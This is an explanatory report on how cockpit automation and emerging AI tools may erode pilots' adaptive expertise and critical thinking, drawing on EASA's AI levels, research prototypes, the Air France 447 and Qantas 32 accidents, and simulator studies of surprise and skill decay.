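# Preserving adaptive expertise and critical thinking in pilots who work with AI

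## What adaptive expertise is, and what AI does in the cockpit

Adaptive expertise is the ability to understand and solve new problems in one's own field, beyond carrying out practised procedures well. Airline pilots seldom need it, because most flights go to plan and there is usually a checklist when something breaks. It matters on the rare flight where no checklist fits, or where automated systems have failed or show false information. Such systems have done much of the routine flying on airliners for decades. Manufacturers and research institutes are now developing tools, usually built with machine learning, that also interpret the situation or recommend what to do. Pilots who rely on this help may lose the ability to manage without it, and new pilots may never develop that ability. Most of the evidence comes from airline pilots using the older automation, so it applies to AI tools only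 with some caution.

### Routine and adaptive expertise

The Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine from adaptive expertise in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986). In their account, routine experts perform familiar tasks quickly and accurately, while adaptive experts also understand why a procedure works and so can change it, or invent another, when circumstances change. Repetition alone tends to produce routine expertise. Hatano and Inagaki expected adaptive expertise to grow where the task varies, where mistakes do little enough harm that people can experiment, and where colleagues value understanding as well as results. Everyday airline flying offers little of the first two conditions, because airlines work hard to make each flight like the last and pilots don't experiment with passengers aboard.

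Carbonell and colleagues reviewed the later research in *How Experts Deal with Novel Situations* (2014). They concluded that adaptive experts differ from routine experts more in how they organize their knowledge than in how much they know, and that adaptive experts' knowledge is more general and less tied to the situations in which they learned it.

In the simulator, crews of twin-engine airliners repeatedly rehearse losing an engine just after take-off. They keep the aircraft straight with the rudder, climb to a safe height, confirm which engine has failed and shut it down. A crew that does this smoothly is showing routine expertise, which is what the situation calls for.

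Now suppose that on the way to a diversion airport the fuel on the good engine's side starts to fall faster than the engine can burn it. Following a checklist for uneven tanks, the crew would open a valve so that the running engine can draw fuel from the other side, but if the leak is close to that engine, this could drain the other tank as well. Following a checklist for a fuel leak, they might shut down the engine on the leaking side, which is now the only engine they have. Each checklist is sound for a single fault, but neither covers a fuel leak when one engine has already failed. The crew needs adaptive expertise to work out, from what they know of the fuel system, where the fuel is going, how much time that leaves and which airport is within reach.

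Long experience does not guarantee adaptive expertise. Wickens and Dehais (2019), in *Expertise in Aviation*, point out that accident reports contain many fatal errors by experienced pilots, and that experience is often a poor way to learn decision-making. They report that pilots go on to land from 97% of unstabilised approaches, those in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled on its path, and that the outcome is typically satisfactory. Such landings may teach pilots that bad approaches are acceptable.

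Critical thinking is narrower than adaptive expertise. It means testing one's own picture of a situation, or someone else's advice, against the evidence before acting on it. In the fuel example, one of the pilots thinks critically by asking whether "uneven tanks" really explains the gauges. Adaptive expertise depends on that kind of doubt, but a pilot can rightly reject the obvious explanation and still not know what to do next. The pilot must also understand the aircraft well enough to find a better explanation, which psychologists call sensemaking, and to form a plan. Critical thinking is also useful on ordinary flights, such as when a pilot checks a familiar-sounding clearance against the chart.

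### From the autopilot to the AI tool

Wickens and Dehais divide the pilot's work into four main tasks, in descending order of priority: aviate (keep the aircraft flying), navigate, communicate and manage the aircraft's systems. Conventional automation (cockpit systems that follow fixed, programmed rules) now does much of the aviating and navigating.

The autopilot moves the control surfaces to hold what the pilot has selected, such as a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. The autothrottle adjusts engine thrust, often to hold a chosen speed. The flight director calculates steering commands like those the autopilot follows but only displays them, as bars or a marker on the main flight display. A pilot flying by hand steers to match. The flight management computer holds the route and the aircraft's weight and performance figures. It uses these to calculate a path and speeds for the whole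 flight, and can send them to the other three systems. On a typical flight the crew enters the route at the gate, engages the autopilot within minutes of take-off, and from then on mostly selects, checks and watches.

"Flying by hand" can mean different things. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but keeps the flight director on is practising control movements while a computer still works out most of what those movements should be.

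Conventional automation behaves in knowable ways, though it can confuse a crew, most often about which mode it is in. Kirwan (2025), in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, notes that a programmed machine with stable inputs does exactly what its program specifies, and that an analyst can explain all of its behaviour, however complex the code. Pilots can learn the rules in the classroom and rehearse the failures in the simulator.

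An AI tool is a system, usually built by machine learning, that interprets a situation, advises the pilot or acts under the pilot's oversight. Its developers train a model on examples rather than writing out its rules, so its behaviour depends heavily on which examples they used. A model that finds runways in camera images might pass thousands of tests and then miss a runway half covered in snow, and nobody could have predicted that failure by reading the code. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and their equipment in Europe. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that developers may find it hard to specify the behaviour of such systems fully in advance, and that changes in operating context or data quality can affect them.

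AI tools can also be opaque to pilots. Kirwan argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI tool's calculations unless designers add a layer of explanation. With an autopilot, the crew usually checks whether it is doing what they selected, but when an AI tool ranks three airports for a diversion, they have to judge whether the ranking is right, and they may not be able to see the information they need to do that.

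### EASA's levels of AI

The most influential classification in European aviation sorts AI applications by how much authority the human keeps. EASA set it out in detail in a March 2024 concept paper, which defines authority as the ability to make decisions without approval from the other member of the team. The scheme builds on an older model from human-factors research that splits any task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Roughly, an application's level rises as it takes on later stages and as the human has less power to intervene. EASA's 2026 conference paper also describes a Level 0.

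| Level | What the system does | Pilot's authority | Cockpit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct contact with the user and no link to decisions | Unaffected | Illustration: software that sorts engine readings in flight for engineers to study later |
| 1A | Helps the pilot take in or analyse information | Full | Visual landing guidance that picks out the runway in a camera image |
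| 1B | Helps the pilot choose between options | Full | A tool that recognises a controller's speech and suggests the radio frequency for the pilot to confirm |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the pilot's direction | Full | Automatic taxiing along a route the crew has confirmed |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself and re-divides tasks with the pilot in real time | Partial | Proxima, an imaginary virtual co-pilot |
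| 3A | Decides and acts; the human can override it only where safety requires, after an alert | Limited | Illustration: an airliner that flies itself while a supervisor on the ground waits for alerts |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | Illustration: the same aircraft without the supervisor |

The illustrations for Levels 0 and 3 are hypothetical. EASA's own example for Level 3A is an operator who monitors a fleet of drones and can end one drone's flight after an alert. The agency's detailed guidance did not cover Level 3 until June 2026, when EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the concept paper. The draft covers operations in which the human may be remote or absent.

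Proxima is imaginary because EASA could find no compelling Level 2 example outside research when it wrote the 2024 paper. In the scenario, the autopilot fails while a single pilot is descending towards Frankfurt, and the pilot has to fly the approach by hand. Meanwhile, Proxima can handle the navigation entries, the radio and the aircraft's configuration, and it takes charge of identifying and managing failures. Without Proxima, a crew would need adaptive expertise to diagnose those failures.

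The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests. The taxiing example, which EASA prepared with Boeing, includes a system that reads clearances back to ground control without asking the crew. Under the paper's definitions, this gives the pilot only partial authority, which would point to Level 2B. The example is still classified as Level 2A, as the closest overall match, although the general guidance is to assume the higher level when in doubt.

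Kirwan places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, because no civil cockpit today has a system that negotiates with the pilot and starts tasks on its own initiative. But the earlier step from 1A to 1B may matter as much for the pilot's reasoning. At 1B the pilot keeps full authority, but the system supplies the options, and EASA acknowledges that it may present only some of the possible ones. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* points out that crews would still make the final decision but would no longer devise the solutions, and that it remains to be seen whether they can stay as engaged as they are now.

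### Cockpit AI in late 2026

Certified products are the hardest category to find examples of. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency's framework would allow it to certify a first Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). A legal route already existed, since by 2023 EASA was applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. But the existence of a route does not show that any product has been certified. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a September 2026 conference where developers demonstrated their systems while EASA's proposed rules were still in preparation.

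Under its 2024 guidance, EASA also will not at first approve AI components trained on labelled examples if they include items in the two most safety-critical classes of airborne equipment. Early cockpit AI will therefore probably consist of aids whose errors the pilot is supposed to catch, so the pilot's critical thinking becomes part of the safety case.

Development is faster for small private aircraft. Siff (2026), in *AI Comes to the Cockpit*, counted more than a dozen companies working on AI-related cockpit products, and found some products for this market already on sale. The count uses "AI" broadly. Of the three companies he profiles, PlaneDNA digitises maintenance records, which has little to do with flying. The other two are closer to the pilot's work. Merlin is developing a virtual safety pilot, and Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras to spot collision hazards.

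Other systems have flown in tests. Daedalean and the helicopter maker Leonardo have tried out AI aids for traffic detection, navigation and landing, according to Aviation Week. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reported in late September that Dassault had flown two AI cockpit algorithms intended for a version of the Rafale fighter due in the 2030s.

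Research prototypes for airline cockpits are mostly used in simulators, and they assist with more of the pilot's thinking than anything on the market. Kirwan describes two from HAIKU, a European research project. COMBI helps a two-pilot crew that can reach neither its destination nor its planned alternate. Finding another airport means weighing fuel, runway length, weather, ground handling and passengers' onward connections, which can take a crew 12 to 15 minutes. COMBI offers up to three airports in under a minute, and the crew can query the selection before choosing. FOCUS supports a single pilot after a sudden shock such as a lightning strike. It uses body sensors to detect the startle reaction, tracks where the pilot is looking, and highlights the instrument the pilot needs next under the emergency procedure. Airline pilots have flown with FOCUS in two simulations, and Kirwan reports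 in general terms that it helped them regain control quickly. Both prototypes are designed for situations that are at least partly foreseen. FOCUS in particular relies on standard procedures, so it is less useful when no procedure fits.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built similar assistants. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes a trial of AIR-DA meant to show how it affects pilots' situational awareness, workload and decisions. According to DLR (2025), pilots faced three flight situations, each once with AIR-DA and once without, and the researchers also wanted to know how far pilots would trust it. Another DLR demonstrator, IPAS, recommends options during time-critical events, according to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*.

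Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are at an earlier stage in the cockpit. Kirwan (2025) thought that EU law ruled them out of safety-critical systems for now. Airbus nonetheless signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026. Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) lists the first uses Airbus has in mind.

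FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is an example of a system that has been demonstrated so far. It is named after an established decision-making model and takes a crew in an abnormal situation through the model's steps: facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. Ryan describes it as a way to organise operational information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker and can trace the tool's reasoning. Based on these descriptions, it would belong at Level 1B.

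It was one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition that EASA ran alongside its September conference. Being a finalist is little indication of the system's maturity, since EASA had invited entries for any "concept or product". There is also little evidence that the system works. In an undated sales brochure, *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, Kairos Aeroespacial claims to have validated the tool in an Airbus A350 simulator, but doesn't give the results or the number of crews. The company is still looking for investors to fund certification.

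In its brochure, Kairós contrasts its tool favorably with "improvisation" and with decisions that rest on experience and intuition under stress. Yet a crew may have to decide in these ways when no procedure fits. A tool like this could usefully structure the crew's reasoning or do it for them, depending largely on who fills in the facts and the options.

### The question for training

In human-AI teaming, a pilot and an AI share tasks and decisions, and the pilot can override the AI. *Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) argues that this draws on critical thinking and adaptive expertise, which aviation has traditionally associated with experienced pilots but has not properly included in its training syllabuses. The paper recommends that trainers treat both as core competencies and develop them deliberately.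 Otherwise, it warns, pilots may follow every procedure correctly and still be ill-prepared to question an AI output or to resolve a conflict between the system's recommendation and their own judgement.

The paper by Ziakkas and colleagues is conceptual. They describe their method as qualitative and concerned with the lived experience of pilots and instructors, but they report no participants, simulator trials or pilot performance data. They also write about systems that learn from their operational environment and change over time, whereas EASA's 2024 guidance covers only models that developers have frozen by the time of approval.

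They ask how to redesign training so that AI stays compatible with human strengths and limits. This assumes that training can preserve adaptive expertise and critical thinking in people who work with AI every day, but only evidence from pilots can settle whether it does.

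## How pilots handle a situation they were not trained for

When something happens that training has not covered, a pilot has to get from the first odd sign to a plan that works. Six steps cover most of the process. The fuel leak described earlier, on an aircraft already flying on one engine, can serve as the example:

1. A sign does not fit. The fuel on the good engine's side is falling faster than the engine can burn it.
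2. The pilot notices the mismatch and is surprised.
3. The pilot looks for an explanation, such as uneven tanks, a faulty gauge or a leak.
4. The pilot tests the explanation. If the fuel burned plus the fuel remaining comes to less than the aircraft took off with, some of it has probably leaked away.
5. The pilot makes a plan, which here means working out how long the fuel will last and turning towards an airport within that time.
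6. The pilot checks that the plan is working, by watching whether the fuel falls at the expected rate.

Crews rarely go through these steps just once and in order. If their explanation fails the test, they have to look for another, and someone has to keep flying the aircraft throughout. Airlines teach mnemonics such as FOR-DEC to help crews keep to some order under pressure. Steps 3 and 4 are sensemaking, and critical thinking stops a pilot from skipping the test.

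### Frames

In 2007, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues published the data-frame theory, an influential account of how people make sense of situations. A frame is a structure, such as a story, map or plan, that links separate pieces of information and gives them meaning. People build frames from experience, and an active frame affects what they look at and how they interpret it. Landman (2019), in a thesis on startle and surprise in pilots, uses the theory to explain why crews misread emergencies.

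When information does not fit the frame, a person can respond in three ways. A pilot who decides that the fuel gauge is misleading keeps the frame. A pilot who accepts the reading but can explain it with one more detail, such as the engine having fed from only one side, extends the frame. If the reading is right and no added detail will explain it, the pilot has to replace the frame, which psychologists call reframing. People tend to avoid reframing, perhaps because it takes the most effort.

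Landman discusses a 2013 incident near Brisbane that shows how pilots can keep using an old frame after the situation has changed. A Boeing 737 began to climb unexpectedly because the crew had selected an autopilot mode by mistake. They soon noticed and disconnected the autopilot. Later, during the descent, the aircraft began to bank left because of a slight rudder deflection that the autopilot had been correcting. The crew blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

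Landman also tested the effect of expectations directly, by misleading people about which way an aircraft was banked and then asking them to level the wings. The false expectation led them to misread the artificial horizon, the instrument that displays the bank, and make steering errors. The participants were not pilots, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a trained crew.

### When the situation looks familiar

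Experienced pilots can usually skip most of the six steps. In earlier work, from 1993, Klein described recognition-primed decisions, in which an expert recognises a situation as a familiar type and a suitable action comes to mind with it. A pilot who feels the aircraft swing to one side just after take-off recognises an engine failure and presses the rudder pedal without listing options. Chess masters similarly take in a whole position at a glance, but only if the position makes sense as part of a game.

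This shortcut is fast and mostly right, but it can go wrong when an unfamiliar problem resembles a familiar one. In 2005 the crew of West Caribbean Airways Flight 708 switched on the anti-icing systems at an altitude where the engines could not both supply them and maintain the aircraft's speed. The aircraft stalled: its wings met the air at too steep an angle and lost much of their lift. The stall also disturbed the airflow into the engines, reducing their power further. As Landman reads the accident report, the captain mistook the stall for an engine failure and pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to lower it. The first officer told him twice that the aircraft was stalling.

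More experience does not clearly help pilots handle unfamiliar problems. Landman cites some studies in which expert pilots assessed such problems better and more flexibly, and others in which expertise made no difference or was slightly harmful. One possible reason is that years of normal flights make a pilot's frames more rigid, which would fit Hatano and Inagaki's view of repetition.

### Surprise, startle and stress

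Surprise is the mismatch between what a person expects and what happens. Startle is a brief bodily reaction to a sudden, intense event, and its first measurable signs appear within 10 to 20 milliseconds. The two often occur together, but not always. A lightning strike can startle a pilot who is flying through a thunderstorm and half expects it, while an autopilot that quietly does something odd can surprise a crew without startling anyone.

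*Dealing With Unexpected Events on the Flight Deck* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) combines startle and surprise in one conceptual model. In normal flight, the pilot continuously perceives, judges and acts in a cycle, with the active frame guiding each part. A sudden threat triggers a fast, partly automatic judgement and a startle reaction. A mismatch with the frame that is large enough for the pilot to notice causes surprise and calls for slower, more deliberate judgement, and sometimes for reframing.

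Both reactions can cause stress, which in the model impairs slow judgement and reframing the most. Stress takes up working memory and makes it harder to switch between complex tasks. Attention drifts from the pilot's goals to whatever is loudest or most threatening. People under stress also prefer simple, familiar solutions, even when there are signs that these do not apply. A pilot who has dropped one frame and not yet found another may end up reacting to events one at a time, without a plan.

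On Landman's account, crews get into trouble mainly because they have to reframe the situation under pressure, and fright makes that harder. If startle were the main problem, relaxation techniques or repeated exposure to loud bangs might be enough to prepare them. Flight 708 gives some support to Landman's view, because its crew seem to have fixed on the wrong explanation without being severely startled first. But Landman and her colleagues chose their accident cases to illustrate the model, so those cases cannot test it.

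Pilots report surprise much more often than startle. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle*, an analysis of a US incident database for 1994 to 2013 found 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle, though such counts depend partly on the words pilots use. Startle can still impair performance. Landman cites work by the psychologist Richard Thackray in which startle disrupted pilots' performance on a tracking task for at least 30 seconds. In a 2026 simulator study, *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, stronger startle reactions were associated with slower responses to a secondary listening task.

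### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

Two copilots were at the controls at 35,000 feet, at night and near storm clouds, while the captain rested. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrottle. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, which the aircraft uses to measure its airspeed, and the computers had rejected the conflicting readings. The flight controls also switched to a backup mode that no longer prevented a stall.

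The copilots first noticed the autopilot's disconnection, which set off an alarm. The faulty speed readings were much less conspicuous. The copilot in the right-hand seat took the controls, as he had learned to do. He made large movements to the left and right and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, far too much for that altitude. The BEA attributes the violence of these first movements to startle and a lack of practice hand-flying at high altitude. It could offer only possible reasons why he kept pulling back.

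Within about ten seconds both men had noticed a problem with the airspeed. Neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, although each had practised the fault in the simulator during the previous six months. The simulator exercise had included no failure messages, but now they were filling the screen. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autothrottle, without identifying the airspeed readings as the cause. The second copilot read them out in no clear order. According to the BEA, the crew may have concluded that they had a much more complex failure.

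The pilots still had evidence they could check their understanding against. The second copilot saw that the aircraft was climbing and told his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb, and the second copilot went back to looking for the fault. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. Neither man mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and continued to pull the nose up.

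The BEA thinks he may have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He could have mistaken the shaking of the stall for an effect of high speed, and one of the messages showed a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director had also just reappeared on his display, with a command to pitch the nose up. He may have followed it, which would make this partly a case of a pilot trusting wrong guidance from conventional automation. He applied full thrust, which is part of the response to a stall, but less than a minute later he cut it to idle, which suits an aircraft flying too fast. He never said what he was trying to achieve, so the second copilot had no plan to check.

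The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning then stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, because the measured speeds had dropped too low for the warning system to work. When the pilot flying later pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning came back, so the crew's one correct action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

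The BEA found that almost all the crews in earlier incidents who had heard a stall warning after losing their airspeed readings also thought it irrelevant. The investigators believed that a better understanding of the physics of high-altitude flight could have helped the copilots considerably, because they would have known that such a steep climb was using up their speed. In Hatano and Inagaki's terms, the pilots had practised the response but did not understand the situation well enough to see that they needed it.

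### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulics, but all 469 people on board survived. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the accident.

The crew heard two loud bangs while climbing through about 7,000 feet. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, used the autopilot to level off and hold the heading. When the autothrottle did not respond, he pulled back the thrust levers himself. He waited until the aircraft was steady before asking the first officer to start on the dozens of failure messages, many of which had a procedure attached.

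A failed engine did not explain so many faults in so many systems. But the crew knew that they could control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, so they had time. They decided to hold near Singapore, close enough to land quickly if things got worse, and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages. One pilot went into the cabin to look at the wing and saw the damage and the leaking fuel. The crew decided against some of the fuel transfers that the on-screen instructions called for because they doubted that the fuel system was intact.

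De Crespigny later said he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked, as if he were building a simple light aircraft from the remaining parts. This is reframing in Landman's sense, although the account is the captain's own recollection.

The crew planned to return to Singapore and land with the aircraft overweight and its brakes weakened. Their first attempt to calculate the landing distance gave no result. They then removed the entry for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and found that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They tested how the aircraft handled before the approach, and again in the landing configuration. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

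The two crews faced very different circumstances, so comparing them does not show that one reasoned well and the other badly. Qantas 32 had five pilots in the cockpit, because a check captain was assessing de Crespigny and another captain was supervising the check captain. One pilot could fly while others read messages, calculated or went to look at the wing. They also had reliable airspeed readings and nearly two hours to think. Air France 447 had only two copilots in the cockpit for the first minute and a half, and within the first minute the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly safely. Even if the conditions had matched, two flights would be too few to prove a general claim about adaptive expertise, especially two that became famous for how they ended.

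### Does practised skill survive surprise?

In a study published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams came close to changing only what pilots expected while keeping the emergencies the same. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic 747 simulator and gave them emergencies, including stalls and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind), the way airlines normally practise them. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, all 18 responded correctly every time. The pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in ways they had not met in training.

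Geven's explanation was that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognising the emergency. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall practises only the response. The result fits this explanation but does not establish it. The emergencies were less familiar in form as well as less expected, so some may have been harder to identify. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that the researchers also did not report checking how surprised the pilots were.

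Landman and her colleagues compared how pilots handled expected and unexpected stalls. Twenty airline pilots individually practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, including four stalls, in a moving simulator. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once expected and once unexpected, and half faced the unexpected one first. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot that it would come at a certain landmark. For the unexpected one, they said that the practice was over and that the next part dealt with sensory illusions. While the pilot looked down at a scale to rate any motion sickness, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

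The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria from the standard US procedure. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots met each one.

| Step in the recovery | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle early | 11 | 6 |
| Begin by lowering the nose | 16 | 6 |
| Keep the nose low enough, for long enough, to avoid further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 | 3 |

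When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots met fewer of the criteria and none met more. They took an average of 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall and 2.0 seconds to the expected one, but part of the difference may be because they had looked away. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 for the unexpected stall and 1.4 for the expected one, so the deception worked. Their reported anxiety did not differ significantly, and their heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both cases. This gives some support to the idea that surprise can harm performance without extra stress, although the pilots also said that the unexpected stall startled them more.

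Surprise had a modest practical effect. Every pilot recovered safely, although they lost about 190 feet more height on average when surprised. The pilots had recently refreshed the skill but had not drilled it thoroughly, and many missed steps even when they knew that the stall was coming, so Landman and her colleagues could not rule out that full proficiency would protect against surprise. The pilots also flew alone, with no colleague to notice a missed step, in a cockpit styled after the Boeing 737, which was the main aircraft of only five of them.

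Other experiments support the same conclusion, though they also have weaknesses. In one that Landman describes, Schroeder and colleagues misled pilots about what to expect and then presented them with a stall during the final approach. The pilots had practised the recovery many times, but 78% made errors in it. However, the study had no comparison group that expected the stall. Martin and colleagues had pilots break off a landing approach, once normally and once after a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. After the noise, a third of the pilots started the manoeuvre late, even though the noise did not require any change of plan.

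All these experiments used conventional aircraft systems, and none gave pilots advice from an AI tool. They also tested only tasks for which the pilots already had a procedure. They therefore measured how well pilots use routine expertise when they are unprepared, which is only the first part of handling a problem that has no procedure. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) came closer to testing the rest in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, an experiment on varied training that ended with a problem new to the pilots.

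## How flying and thinking skills fade when automation does the work

In the stall experiments, surprise disrupted a skill that the pilots had recently practised. Crews may have gone years without using other skills they need when automation fails. Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. Researchers also call it deskilling when people lose the skill because a machine does the work.

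Pilots risk losing both manual control skills (scanning the instruments and moving the controls by hand) and cognitive flying skills (keeping track of position, planning ahead, and recognising and diagnosing failures). Adaptive expertise depends mostly on the cognitive skills, which also seem to fade faster, although studies disagree about how well manual control lasts. The studies of airline pilots all concern conventional automation or time away from flying, not AI tools.

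### Why disuse harms some skills more than others

In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer published a study of how people forget instrument flying, in which the pilot relies on the instruments rather than the view outside. They trained two groups in a simulator, giving one twice as much training as the other, and tested both after four months without practice. Both groups could still control the aircraft well, and any loss of accuracy was too small to matter in operation, but their memory for procedures had faded enough to matter.

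Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) conclude from that study, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, that pilots who learn hand-eye skills well need to practise them only occasionally, but that they need to practise cognitive skills more often, however well they first learned them. US rules follow a similar pattern. Pilots who carry no passengers can go almost two years without flying and still fly in good visibility, but the limit for instrument flying, which is more cognitively demanding, is six months.

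Steve Casner, who led the 2014 study, explained the difference in Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014). People learn hand-eye skills by repetition, as they learn to ride a bicycle, and tend to keep them. Cognitive skills require them to stop and think about the situation and their past experience. Feedback may also matter, because a pilot who drifts off altitude can see the altimeter move and correct the error, but one who forgets a step in a procedure may get no sign of the mistake.

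Automation leaves skills unused in a different way than a four-month break does, because the pilots are still in the cockpit and are supposed to follow what the computers do. When the flight management computer calculates a new point to start the descent, for example, the crew should check it with a rough calculation of their own. Casner and his colleagues reasoned that pilots who actually followed the computers' work would keep their cognitive skills, while those who set up the automation and stopped thinking about it would lose them.

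### Airline pilots without their usual help

To test this, Casner and colleagues recruited 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots and observed each in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. Each flew with a copilot working for the researchers, who carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and didn't point out problems.

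The researchers first tested manual control at three levels of automation. At the highest level, the autopilot flew the programmed route. At the middle level, the pilot flew by hand but followed the flight director's steering commands, with the autothrottle on. At the lowest level, the pilot flew on "raw data", working out the control movements from the basic instruments. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying on raw data to maintain their skills, while 11 at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

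The pilots generally stayed on course but had more trouble with speed, especially on the missed approach, when a pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. On raw data, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 with the flight director. The paper's text reverses these figures, apparently by mistake. The table lists the higher figure under raw data, as does the copy printed by Werfelman (2015) in *Use It or Lose It*.

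The paper concludes that the pilots' manual control skills were rusty but mostly intact. That seems a little generous, since the pilots missed more than a third of their speed targets in one phase of flight. The paper recommends more practice flying on raw data and suggests that following a flight director probably isn't enough to keep instrument scanning sharp.

In the navigation test, the pilots had to use radio beacons on the ground instead of the flight management computer. They had to keep track of the aircraft's position, notice when it reached each point and set up the equipment for the next leg, all of which the computer normally does.

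All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in this kind of navigation, but none had practised it recently. Fifteen could still tune a beacon, and 15 could fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one flew the arrival, approach and missed approach without a scored navigation error. Four failed to start a descent they had just read from the chart and said aloud. Seven misjudged the missed approach point, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must give up the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six did not fly the published heading after abandoning the approach. Most of these errors happened because the pilots lost track of what should happen next.

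The researchers then introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the alerts that normally identify such faults. In two, the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, but other cockpit instruments still gave correct readings. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading wrong, a more complete version of the problem that began the Air France 447 accident. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

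| What the pilot did | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeeds wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 (69%) | 10 (63%) | 15 (94%) |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 (81%) | 9 (56%) | 15 (94%) |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 (75%) | 6 (38%) | 15 (94%) |

Nearly every pilot noticed each fault, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with a working one. This was a basic failure of critical thinking, since they only had to look at another instrument. All five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. At least nine pilots both strayed and correctly diagnosed the fault, so many of them probably diagnosed it only after the altitude alert sounded.

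When the airspeed readings failed, the pilots could not find the correct speed by checking other instruments. Fifteen pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings before they resolved the problem, and the other half had between four and 13.

Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may have pilots rehearse only a few familiar faults. If so, pilots would gain routine expertise in those faults without learning how to investigate a new one.

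### Wandering minds

The researchers tested whether automation frees pilots to think ahead, as it is meant to. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. In the manual control test, unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers with the autopilot on, 12% when the pilots followed the flight director by hand and 7% when they flew on raw data. In the navigation test, unrelated thoughts made up 20% of the answers with the flight management computer and 5% without it.

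Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was .56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly, at .76, with the number of stall warnings after the airspeed failure. The researchers found no link between mind-wandering and errors in manual control.

This pattern fits the idea that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following along with the automation. Casner and colleagues suggest that the poorer performers had lost that habit and that their skills had decayed as a result. But some pilots may simply be less attentive, and would daydream more and make more errors without having lost any skill. The researchers also measured mind-wandering on a single day, so they had to infer the pilots' habits over the previous years. With only 16 pilots, the correlations are imprecise. By a standard calculation, the 95%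 confidence interval runs from about .1 to .8 for the navigation errors and from about .4 to .9 for the stall warnings.

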